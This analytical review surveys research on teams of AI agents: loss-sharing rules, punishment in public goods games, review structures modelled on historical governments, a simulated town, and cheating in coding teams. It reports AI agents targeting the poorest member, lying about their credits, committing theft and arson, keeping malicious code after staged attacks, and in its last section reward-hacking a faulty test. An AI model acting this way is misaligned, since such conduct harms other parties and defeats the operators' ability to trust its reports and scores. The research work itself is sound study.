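For an operator who doesn't know which model will turn up, all-or-nothing has the lowest average across the seven models, at 9 per cent. The random rule averages 19 per cent and is not the safest on average for any model. However, it is never more than 21 points worse than a model's best rule, while each of the other four rules is at least 32 points worse for some model. An operator who mainly wants to limit the damage from a population shift should therefore choose at random who drops out.

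### How far capability explains the results

The table alone can't show that capability is responsible, because the models differ in other ways too. One pattern suggests that it is, since the two most capable models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, are the only ones that often fail under all-or-nothing. If failure were unrelated to capability, the chance that the two failing models would be the top two is 1 in 21. But anyone would notice this pattern only after seeing the results, and the same two models differ widely under other rules. With the vote, for example, Gemini 3 Pro loses 18 per cent of its agents and GPT-5.1 loses 76 per cent.

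Comparing models from the same developer holds more factors constant. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano belong to the same generation and differ mainly in size. The larger one loses slightly more agents under every rule except all-or-nothing, but the rules rank in nearly the same order for both. Claude Haiku 4.5 also loses more agents than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku under these four rules, including 27 points more under poorest out. In both pairs the stronger model does worse, but all-or-nothing remains the safest rule. Between Google's two models, the safest rule changes from all-or-nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to richest out for Gemini 3 Pro. Because these models differ in both size and generation, the comparison cannot show which one accounts for the change.

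Results from a much larger set of games suggest that a model's cooperation depends more on its developer than on its capability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and various auctions. The models were similarly good at competing and coordinating, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Developer explained more of this variation than model size, reasoning ability or generation did.

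Four of Chen's models are among these 25, and how often they cooperated in Affonso's games poorly predicted how they did in Chen's. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 per cent of the time in Affonso's games and GPT-4.1 nano only 15 per cent. Yet averaged over Chen's five rules, GPT-4.1 nano lost 11 per cent of its agents, the fewest of all seven models, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 26 per cent. A regulator who approved models for their cooperativeness would therefore have favoured the one that lost more agents.

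More detailed results might be more useful than an overall score. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. A rule like all-or-nothing, which delays all consequences until the last round, may work badly for such a model. The games differ somewhat, though, because an agent that refuses to pay at the end of Chen's game may drop out along with everyone else.

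### Eliminating the poorest agent

Poorest out is not the outright safest rule for any of the seven models in any context. Some other rule always does at least as well, so an operator who knows the population never needs it. But replacing it without knowing the population could increase losses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, switching from poorest out to richest out would raise losses from 19 to 42 per cent.

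Chen makes the stronger claim that poorest out is hazardous for every population, and bases it partly on the Institutional Alignment Gap. This is the share of agents a model loses under a rule, minus the share that simulated cooperative players lose under the same rule. The simulated players aim for the outcome with the most survivors but make a random payment a tenth of the time. The gap for poorest out is positive for every model, from 11 to 67 points, while the gap for the random rule is always negative.

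Much of this contrast comes from the simulated players, who lose 4 per cent under poorest out and 79 per cent under the random rule. With GPT-4.1 nano, the two rules differ by only 6 points in the share of agents lost but by 81 points in the gap. The gap shows how much better a group could have done under a given rule, but it is not a good way to choose between rules.

A second piece of evidence is that the poorest agent dropped out in 30 to 87 per cent of games under this rule, depending on the model. This alone does not show that the others intended it, because the poorest agent drops out after any failed round. But some agents said this was their plan. In one game with resources of 0, 2 and 10 and a threshold of 12, an agent wrote that it would contribute nothing so that the poorest would drop out, then contribute 12 in the last round and survive alone. The plan was impossible because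 no agent in that game could ever have had more than 10 units to contribute.

### Hiding who will bear the loss

To find out what causes the targeting, Chen ran 952 more games with GPT-5.1, the model that lost the most agents under poorest out. In some of them, the prompt no longer said that the poorest agent would drop out, although the rule still applied. In games with a single round, this reduced the share in which the poorest agent dropped out from 81 to 22 per cent. Average payments rose from 29 to 129 per cent of the threshold.

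Chen concludes that naming the loser, not the payoffs, causes the targeting. The payoffs were the same in both versions, but the agents knew more about them when the loser was named. In the example with resources of 1, 5 and 6, B and C can safely hold back only if they know that A will drop out first. Without that information, either might be next, and even a completely selfish agent has more reason to pay. The experiment shows that telling agents who will lose is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether they respond to the name itself or to learning that they are safe. Another of Chen's tests favours the explanation that they respond to the information. Removing dramatic language from the prompt while keeping the information barely changed the result, with the poorest dropping out in 84 per cent of three-round games instead of 87.

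Hiding the target also works less well when agents can learn from experience. Over three rounds, the poorest agent dropped out in 65 per cent of games even when the prompt did not identify it as the target. In almost every game where an agent dropped out, at least one agent inferred the hidden rule from what it had observed. Hiding the target also raised losses under richest out by 29 points over three rounds, because the richest agent was no longer told that it had to pay to save itself.

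The instruction to become the richest explains only part of the targeting. When Chen replaced it with a cooperative goal and named the target, the poorest agent still dropped out in 68 per cent of three-round games.

### Certifying a rule for one population

Because no rule is safest for every model, Chen proposes certifying rules for a particular population and context. The operator first records how unequal the agents' resources are and how demanding the target is, and fixes the exact version of the model. The operator then describes each candidate rule by how concentrated the loss is, whether the rule names a target, and whether the loss falls on richer or poorer agents.

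Next, the operator tests each rule on its own agents. It rejects a rule if the group collapses too often, or if agents too often let a member drop out when the others could have met the target. The operator sets both limits in advance. The certificate lists the rules that pass, the remaining risks and what to monitor. If losses keep falling on the same kind of agent after deployment, the monitoring should raise an alert. The operator must recertify after any change to the model, the prompt, the rule or the software that coordinates the agents.

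The number of tests needed depends on the limits. Four to six games per combination are enough to compare averages over 228 contexts, but too few to certify a rule in any one of them. If a rule never fails in four games, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, an operator needs 59 games without a failure. Testing five rules would then take 295 games, which is manageable for a three-round game but very slow for a team of agents that works for hours on each task.

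Affonso's results support the demand for a new certificate after each change of model. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell with each generation, from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 39 for GPT-4.1 mini and 6 for GPT-5 mini. Among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 per cent to 29 and then 57. Even the minor update from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro coincided with a fall from 56 to 36 per cent. An operator who knew only that the newer model was better could not have predicted whether cooperation would rise or fall.

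The procedure works best for a company that chooses all its agents. In an open market like the vending-machine simulation, any owner could switch to a new model without telling the operator, and the certificate would then cover a population that no longer exists.

### When agents punish one another

In Chen's game, the rule imposes the losses, but groups of people can also discipline their own members. Economists usually study this with a public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. The experimenter multiplies the contributions and divides the result equally among the players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens. In some versions, players can then pay to reduce the earnings of others. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in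 Public Goods Games* (2025) describes 25 years of such experiments on people. The threat of punishment deters free-riding and raises contributions, but punishment lowers the earnings of both the punisher and the punished, so the group is not always better off.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted one of these experiments for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Each agent received another 20 tokens per round, so it would earn 52 if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

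Four models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the original experiment. None of their agents ever free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens, free-rode 69 per cent of the time and usually avoided the group with sanctions. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

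o1-mini differs from models such as Llama 3.3 in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them doesn't establish the title's claim that reasoning is to blame. Three settings of o3-mini offer a better comparison because only the amount of reasoning changes. Average contributions rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, though the last figure comes from a single run. But at the highest setting, the agents earned only 37 tokens each per round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Their contributions alone should have brought them 47.5, so punishment reduced earnings by more than 10 tokens per agent per round.

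Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning from each of four developers. In 100 one-round public goods games, GPT-4o contributed 96 times and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 20 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times with its optional reasoning mode off and 93 times with it on. When the models could pay to punish someone who had treated a third party badly, o1 did so less often than GPT-4o (59 times against 98), but the reasoning versions from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished more than the ordinary ones. These models are old, so the results are better evidence that reasoning can change cooperation than of how current models behave.

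*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) separated the effect of size from that of developer by testing six versions of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In one condition, players could also punish another player by spending one token to remove three of theirs. This option raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The models' final-round contributions without punishment were between 8 and 15.6 tokens, so there was ample room for an increase.

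One likely reason is that the models' contributions did not fall without punishment. They stayed level or rose, whereas people contribute about 0.9 tokens less each round. The models also tended to punish the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model punished low contributors more, but the pattern varied with model size and prompt wording. When the program that read the agents' answers could not parse an answer, it recorded no punishment, so the agents may have punished less than they intended.

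Agents might not think of punishing one another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules they should have in three simulated environments. Across 30 runs, they often proposed penalties for the system or an overseer to apply, but never a rule under which an agent would pay to punish another. An automated search for good rules in the same study did produce such a rule.

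A market's operator should not expect AI agents to police one another just because people do so in similar experiments. These experiments leave open whether fines from the operator would work, since such fines don't depend on other agents being willing to pay for punishment or knowing whom to punish.

### From uniform groups to mixed ones

Chen, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and Teo all tested uniform populations, in which every agent runs the same model. Their results show what can happen when one uniform population replaces another, but populations can also shift in other ways. Seven models can fill the three unequal positions in Chen's game in 343 ways, only seven of which are uniform. Testing all 343 with 59 games for each of five rules would take about 100,000 games for a single context.

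Replacing a single agent can make a group fail. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents paid into a shared pool over ten rounds, with a target of 120 units. If the pool fell short, every agent risked losing its savings. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, because nearly every agent paid exactly its share of 2 units per round. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen3-235B usually paid its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which left the pool 2 units short.

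Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 coped better with the same newcomer because they tended to pay slightly more than they had to. Those extra payments had looked wasteful when each model played only with copies of itself. An operator who had seen only the uniform groups would have preferred Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which reached the target more reliably and at lower cost.

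## Seven review structures tested on three models

Loss-sharing rules apply after a team of agents has fallen short, but operators also decide beforehand how the team works: who proposes a plan, who reviews it, who carries it out, and what happens when they disagree. In April 2026, three researchers released SocialSystemArena, a framework for comparing such structures. They modelled seven structures on historical governments, which also had to organise people with limited knowledge, and tested each one on three language models. The structure that did best with one model came last with another.

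### How an institution becomes a workflow

For each institution, a configuration file sets out the agents, the order in which they act and where the work goes after each decision. An agent's prompt describes its role, the state of the task, the tools it can use and the format its answer must take. The seven institutions follow four patterns:

- Straight chain: each agent hands its work to the next, and no stage has to approve it. The Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol structures work this way.
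- Chain with gates: a gate is a stage at which an agent approves or rejects the work before it goes further. In Tang China, one department drafted policy, a second reviewed it and a third carried it out, so the Tang structure has one gate. The structure based on the US federal government has five.
- Parallel units: several agents work side by side with little coordination, much as the domains of Edo-period Japan ran their own affairs under the shogun.
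- Voting: in the Athenian structure, seven agents with different political leanings vote and the majority decides. An auditor steps in only if the agent carrying out the decision disputes it.

Each structure has its own role descriptions, and the Qin-Han and Edo structures also have an inspector that reads the record after every step and can issue warnings or force a decision. A difference in results between two structures could therefore come from their prompts or extra features rather than their layout.

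### Results on short tasks

The first benchmark, PinchBench, has 23 short office and programming tasks, such as creating a calendar file or sorting emails by urgency. Kilo Code, which made the benchmark, says on its page *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* that scripts grade some tasks, an AI judge grades others, and both grade the rest. The table gives the average score as a percentage, including partial credit.

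| Structure | Pattern | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han | Chain | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet | Chain | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol | Chain | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang | One gate | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal | Five gates | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo | Parallel units | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Voting | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

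An operator who had tested only MiniMax M2.5 would choose the Tang structure. If the operator then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping Tang would lose 60.5 points, because Tang scores 27.2 with that model and the Edo structure scores 87.7. With a switch to Kimi K2.5, keeping Tang would lose 45.7 points.

These gaps are too large to be noise, but some smaller ones may be noise. Each combination of model and structure had one run, and a single task is worth 4.3 points. Tang's lead over Edo with MiniMax is about one task.

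Adding agents did not always help. With MiniMax, all seven structures did better than a single agent, but five did worse with Gemini and five did worse with Kimi.

The more expensive structures also did not reliably do better. Cost depends mainly on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With MiniMax, Tang scored 4.5 points higher than Edo but cost nearly twice as much, using 92,000 tokens per task against Edo's 48,000. The US federal structure used the most tokens, 123,000, and scored 43.0. With Gemini, Edo did better than a single agent and cost slightly less, using 216,000 tokens against 241,000.

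### How rejections use up the step budget

Gate density is the share of a workflow's stages that are gates. It is 0.17 for the Tang structure and 0.56 for the US federal one. A higher density gives the team more chances to catch a mistake, but also to get stuck.

With Kimi, the Tang structure reached the software's limit of 32 steps on 18 of the 23 tasks before the reviewer had approved anything. One agent drafted a proposal, and the reviewer rejected it and the revisions that followed, up to 15 times in a row. Each round of revision and review takes at least two steps. The average task took 26.7 steps and 89,000 tokens, about five times as many tokens as the Mongol chain, which scored three times as high.

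The drafts in a loop like this probably kept failing for the same reason, which would have made further attempts useless. Bad luck is a poor explanation. If a reviewer approves each draft with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 15 rejections in a row is (1 − p)^15, or only 3.5 per cent when p is 0.2. For 78 per cent of tasks to fail this way, p would have to be below 0.02.

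A review helps if the reviewer can tell good work from bad, the drafter can fix what the reviewer objects to, and the software can read the verdict. MiniMax apparently managed all three, since its Tang team needed only 5.9 steps on average and scored above zero on every task. A model can fail at any of them. It might demand a detail as a reviewer that it never supplies as a drafter, or approve a good plan in words that the software does not recognise as approval, which would block the plan.

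The loop does not explain all of the Tang structure's failures. A single Kimi agent, with no reviewer to reject its work, also scored zero on 18 tasks. With Gemini, the Tang team averaged only 5.6 steps, so it was not looping, yet it scored zero on 15 tasks, compared with 4 for a single agent.

The US federal structure avoids loops because a rejection ends the task. This uses fewer resources than endless revision but can block many good proposals. If errors were independent and each of five gates wrongly rejected one good proposal in ten, only 59 per cent of good proposals would get through. A single gate with the same error rate would pass 99 per cent if it allowed one resubmission.

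SocialSystemArena also has an optional safeguard that forces approval after a set number of rejections. It was evidently either off or set too high to rescue Kimi's tasks. Forced approval would have let the work continue, but it would also have let through any proposal the reviewer was right to reject.

Checking can still be well worth doing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams whose agents worked independently with teams whose coordinator checked the results. Errors multiplied 17.2-fold in the independent teams and 4.4-fold in the coordinated ones.

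### Results on longer tasks

The second benchmark, ClaweBench, has 104 tasks that take several steps each. The choice of structure mattered much less here.

| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.0 | 47.3 | 20.0 |
| Qin-Han | 49.8 | 55.0 | 25.4 |
| Soviet | 47.1 | 55.5 | 23.6 |
| Mongol | 46.7 | 51.4 | 23.6 |
| Tang | 44.9 | 49.5 | 21.9 |
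| US federal | 37.9 | 51.5 | 15.7 |
| Edo | 42.6 | 47.8 | 16.7 |
| Athens | 42.5 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

The best and worst structures differ by 8 to 12 points for each model, compared with about 60 on PinchBench. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of longer tasks outweighs the effect of the structure.

The Qin-Han chain is best for both MiniMax and Gemini on ClaweBench, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that a different structure wins for every combination of model and benchmark. All eight options also rank in nearly the same order for these two models. For Kimi, Qin-Han scores only half a point below the Soviet chain. An operator with tasks like these could use the Qin-Han structure for all three models with almost no loss in score.

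### Capability or fit

The researchers claim that the best review structure shifts systematically with a model's capability, but their results are weak evidence for this. If each of three models has a different best structure, those structures will form a sequence however the models are ranked. A systematic pattern would have to predict the best structure for a fourth model, and the researchers did not test a fourth model.

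The three models have no clear ranking. Averaged over all eight options, Kimi is the weakest on PinchBench, at 23.5 per cent, and the strongest on ClaweBench, at 51.0 per cent. Kimi scores higher than the other two on general measures of capability. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) gives it 47 points on an index of many tests, against 42 for MiniMax. On a similar index, Epoch AI puts Kimi at 148 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 140, though the margins of error just overlap. But the programmer Simon Willison describes a February 2026 comparison on software repairs in which MiniMax came third, ahead of Kimi.

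If Kimi is at least as capable as the others, something else must explain its low scores on PinchBench. It may have worked badly with the prompts, tools or output formats of SocialSystemArena. A single Kimi agent got almost full marks on five tasks and zero on the other 18, where a model that merely found the tasks too hard would probably have earned some partial credit. It also used only 4,000 tokens per task, compared with Gemini's 241,000, which suggests that it often stopped before doing the work.

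Kimi has scored much higher on PinchBench in other software. It averages 72.1 per cent over 39 runs on Kilo Code's *MoonshotAI* page, compared with 21.7 as a single agent in SocialSystemArena. MiniMax averages 68.0 per cent over 30 runs on Kilo Code's *MiniMax* page, compared with 31.1 as a single agent in SocialSystemArena. Kilo Code has revised the benchmark, so its averages may not cover exactly the same tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 50 points for Kimi.

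Training does not seem to explain Kimi's results with parallel units either. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* describes how the model's developer rewarded it for creating subagents and dividing work among them, yet Kimi scored 12.3 per cent in the Edo structure. The pattern of the workflow is also a poor predictor, because Kimi's scores in the three straight chains range from 8.7 to 67.3 per cent.

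Small formatting details can greatly affect how well a model performs. *Open-Weights Coding Leader* reports that MiniMax advised users of an earlier model, M2, to keep its reasoning text in the conversation history because the model does worse without it. SocialSystemArena handles retries and token counts the same way for every model. This makes the comparison more orderly but does not make it neutral, since a standard format can suit one model better than another.

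Kim and colleagues provide better evidence on capability. They tested a single agent and four team structures on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The best structure depended largely on the task. Compared with a single agent, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better on financial analysis, while every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse on a planning task. A formula based on features of the task and the team correctly predicted the best structure in 87 per cent of held-out cases. The structures also ranked in much the same order on newer models.

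Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. Kimi's results in SocialSystemArena don't fit this threshold. A single Kimi agent scored 47.3 per cent on ClaweBench, and all seven structures improved on that score. It scored 21.7 per cent on PinchBench, where most structures lowered performance.

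### Choosing a structure for each model

An operator has good reason to test structures again after changing the model, whether capability or fit explains the differences. The team will fail just as badly whether the new model is too weak for the workflow or the software misreads its approvals. Knowing the cause would mainly help the operator choose a remedy, since a problem of fit might need only a new prompt.

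Retesting is cheap for short tasks. Running all eight options on the 23 PinchBench tasks took about 13 million tokens with MiniMax, which costs at most 16 dollars at Kilo Code's listed prices. The operator should use its own tasks, because the winners on PinchBench did not reliably predict the winners on ClaweBench. It should also repeat the closest comparisons, since one run is not enough to rank two structures that differ by a single task. The researchers also suggest having software change the structure during operation, for example when a gate rejects too much.

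An operator who cannot test the structures should probably choose the Qin-Han chain. On PinchBench, it is never more than 37 points behind the best structure for any model, though it is never the best itself. Every other option is at least 41 points behind for at least one model. On ClaweBench, the Qin-Han chain is best or nearly best for all three models.

This advice applies to completing tasks, which is what the study measures, and not to safety. A reviewer that stops a dangerous plan leaves the task unfinished, so it scores no better than a reviewer that blocks a harmless one. The Mongol chain suited Kimi because the work got through, but that is not a reason to choose it when some of the work should be stopped. To choose a structure for safety, an operator would have to include harmful or faulty proposals in the test and count how many each structure caught, as well as how much good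 work it blocked.

Each run also used one model throughout, so the drafter and reviewer had the same strengths and blind spots. Pairing a MiniMax drafter with a Kimi reviewer, then swapping them, would help show which role caused the rejection loop. If Kimi got stuck only as a reviewer, the operator could keep the Tang structure and replace only the reviewer.

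## A simulated town with one kind of model or four

Every team in SocialSystemArena ran on a single model, so the results can't show what happens when different models share one set of rules. For *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town for ten agents and ran five copies of it for 15 days each. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. The roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every town. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agents for businesses.

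### How the town works

The town has more than 40 locations, and agents act through more than 120 tools, including ones for moving, sending messages, running code and searching the internet. Many tools work only in one place. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with 3 credits and earns more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also ask others for credits or steal them.

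Any agent can propose a law, a payment or a sanction, including the removal of another agent. A proposal passes with 70 per cent approval.

Theft, violence and arson are illegal, but agents have tools for all three and nothing prevents their use. Agents must also maintain their influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it, then adds that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator agent is told to "manufacture productive conflict". The towns therefore show how each model handles a rule that conflicts with its incentives, which is harder than obeying a plain ban. Akkil and colleagues also list deception among the forbidden acts, but their published prompts and constitution don't ban lying.

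### Survival, crime and lawmaking

The table combines results from the paper with figures from Emergence AI's website, *Emergence World*, and Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% |
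| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% |

The Grok town died out in about four days. Crime alone can't explain this, because the Gemini town had about the same number of crimes per day (46) and no agents died there. The GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Their low crime count is weak evidence of their disposition, because they took few actions of any kind.

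The Claude agents committed no crimes but told the most verified lies. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits it did not need. Typically, it claimed to have none left when it still had some. A lie told to five agents counts as five cases, so there were fewer than 18 separate incidents. An operator who monitored only crimes would have seen no problems in this town.

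The sources differ somewhat on the approval rate in the mixed town's votes. Akkil and colleagues describe it as close to gridlock, which they define as less than 55 per cent of votes in favour. Emergence AI puts it in the healthy range of 55 to 85 per cent. The table's figure of 63 per cent is derived from Gizmodo's report that 37 per cent of votes were against. In all three accounts, the mixed town disagreed more than any other town that voted.

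Part of the reason may be that the 70 per cent rule is harder to satisfy in a mixed town. Seven of the ten agents had to agree, and no model had more than three agents there, so a law needed support from at least three of the four models. In the Claude town, a proposal that appealed to one agent was likely to appeal to the rest, and the town adopted twelve measures on the first day. The two towns had almost the same number of proposals, but the Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution in all and the mixed town added 15. The rule also became stricter as agents died, because with three voters left, 70 per cent means all three.

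### Who committed the crimes in the mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. The next table shows what percentage of each model's actions broke the rules in the mixed town and in its own town.

| Model | Violations in mixed town | Rate in mixed town | Rate in own town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
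| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

These violations add up to 237, while the company's total for the same town is 352. Akkil and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also count 28 arsons by one agent, Flora, in one part of the paper and 56 in another. Errors of this size probably don't undermine the comparison between models, but they do make small differences unreliable.

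Flora and Mira, both running Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, even though it was the conflict mediator. Violations made up 0.6 per cent of Anchor's actions, compared with 7.8 per cent of Flora's. Akkil and colleagues conclude that violations depend on the model and not the role, but a thirteenfold difference between two agents on the same model suggests that role or chance also matters a lot.

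Grok's rate changed the most, falling to about a tenth of what it was in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the mostly law-abiding population, which they say restrained the Grok agents. This is plausible, but the agents' roles also differed between the two towns. The Grok agents in the mixed town were a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist. The Grok town's rate covers all ten roles, so it also counts agents such as the conflict mediator, who was in a fight within hours of the start. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

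Even if the other agents did make the difference, they may have done so by not retaliating rather than by setting an example. In the Grok town, one agent punched another, the victim hit back, and within 90 minutes the violence had led to theft and threats. Such a feud needs two agents willing to retaliate, so a Grok agent whose neighbours don't hit back may commit fewer crimes simply because it has fewer fights.

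Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest the agents may have developed some restraint. Emergence AI gives a simpler explanation, that seven of them had died. It also reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, an agent voted to remove both itself and its partner after the two turned to arson. If that vote removed both Flora and Mira, the town lost the two agents behind nine-tenths of its crime.

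### What the Claude agents did

One of the two Claude agents, Lovely, never broke the rules. The other, Kade, broke them three times in the 4,122 actions it took in the mixed town. All three violations were on the tenth day and against Flora, which had by then burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole credits from it twice. The paper's main definition of crime covers only punches, thefts and arson, so it excludes the threat.

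Emergence AI describes this more dramatically, writing that Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Verdict also refers to agents in the plural, but the incident involved one agent retaliating against another that had burned down its home.

The two Claude agents spent most of their time on other things. Lovely published a statistical analysis of aggression among the residents and built a monument to the dead. When three agents were left, Kade and Lovely wrote a letter welcoming a new resident, who never arrived. Claude agents also offered credits for votes, which the researchers treat as a minor violation. None of the twelve verified lies in the mixed town came from a Claude agent, and ten came from Gemini agents. In their own town, Claude agents had lied more than any others. With only two Claude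 agents in the mixed town, the difference may be chance, but it is not evidence that living with worse-behaved agents made them less honest.

### Whether the population changed the agents

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. They use the term "normative drift" to mean that an agent gradually adopts its neighbours' norms.

Kade's thefts are weak evidence of drift. An agent disposed to retaliate when attacked would break no rules in a peaceful town and steal from an arsonist in a violent one, without any change in disposition. The evidence would be stronger if Kade had stolen from agents that had done it no harm, or had kept breaking rules after the quarrel, but it did neither.

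The numbers are also too small to establish a change. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town and 4,122 in the mixed one. If a single episode of rule-breaking were equally likely to start at any of these 5,948 actions, it would have a 69 per cent chance of starting in the mixed town.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. An operator can restore order by removing the aggressor if the other agents are only retaliating, but agents that have adopted worse norms may keep misbehaving after it is gone. In either case, a test of Claude agents among themselves would have missed the problem, which is enough to undermine a safety certificate based only on a population of one kind of model.

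Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that the overall outcomes were consistent but specific numbers varied. They published one representative run for each town. This is reasonable evidence for a result as stark as the death of all ten agents, but much weaker evidence for a difference between zero violations and three. The researchers call their observations illustrations and say they draw no causal conclusions about the models.

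The towns also don't separate capability from disposition, because changing the model changes both. For example, the Grok agents used a version without built-in reasoning, and the GPT-5-mini agents seem to have lacked the competence to stay alive. A better experiment would start with ten Claude agents, replace only Flora with a Gemini agent, and run both versions many times. Any change in the other nine would be due to the replacement. As in Chen's game, there are too many mixtures to test them all. Ten agents and four models allow 286 mixtures, even before deciding which model gets which role, and each run takes 15 days.

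Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, a co-author of the paper, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards within the model will keep agents predictable. He recommended a separate layer of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain actions. The company sells such a layer, as Gizmodo points out, but the study did not test one. Software that blocked the arson tool would have prevented the fires, as would any hard limit on access to it, but it would not have stopped agents from lying about their credits or kept the GPT-5-mini agents alive.

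### A second experiment with newer models

Emergence AI repeated the experiment in the summer of 2026 with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes seven towns that each used one kind of model and one town that mixed them. This time the researchers also staged attacks, such as messages that promised free credits to any agent that ran malicious code.

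The Grok town again died out on the fourth day, this time with Grok 4.3. Inc. Russia reports that the town's agents had run out of energy. In each of the other seven towns, agents recognised the malicious messages and warned one another, but some still kept interacting with the material, and some saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) adds that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

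Agents also picked up one another's language. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, one agent coined a warning that the "ledger remembers who", and agents in its town used the phrase almost 5,000 times. In the mixed town, "cold read" came to mean an independent check to settle a dispute, and agents used it 1,472 times. Influence among agents can therefore spread good habits as well as bad ones, although the count doesn't show whether agents made these checks or which models adopted the term.

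### Cheating in teams of coding agents

The towns are realistic in some ways, but too much happens in them at once to trace one agent's influence on another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used a much simpler task in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. This is reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

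Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated, although the record was still empty, so they had no teammate's cheating to copy.

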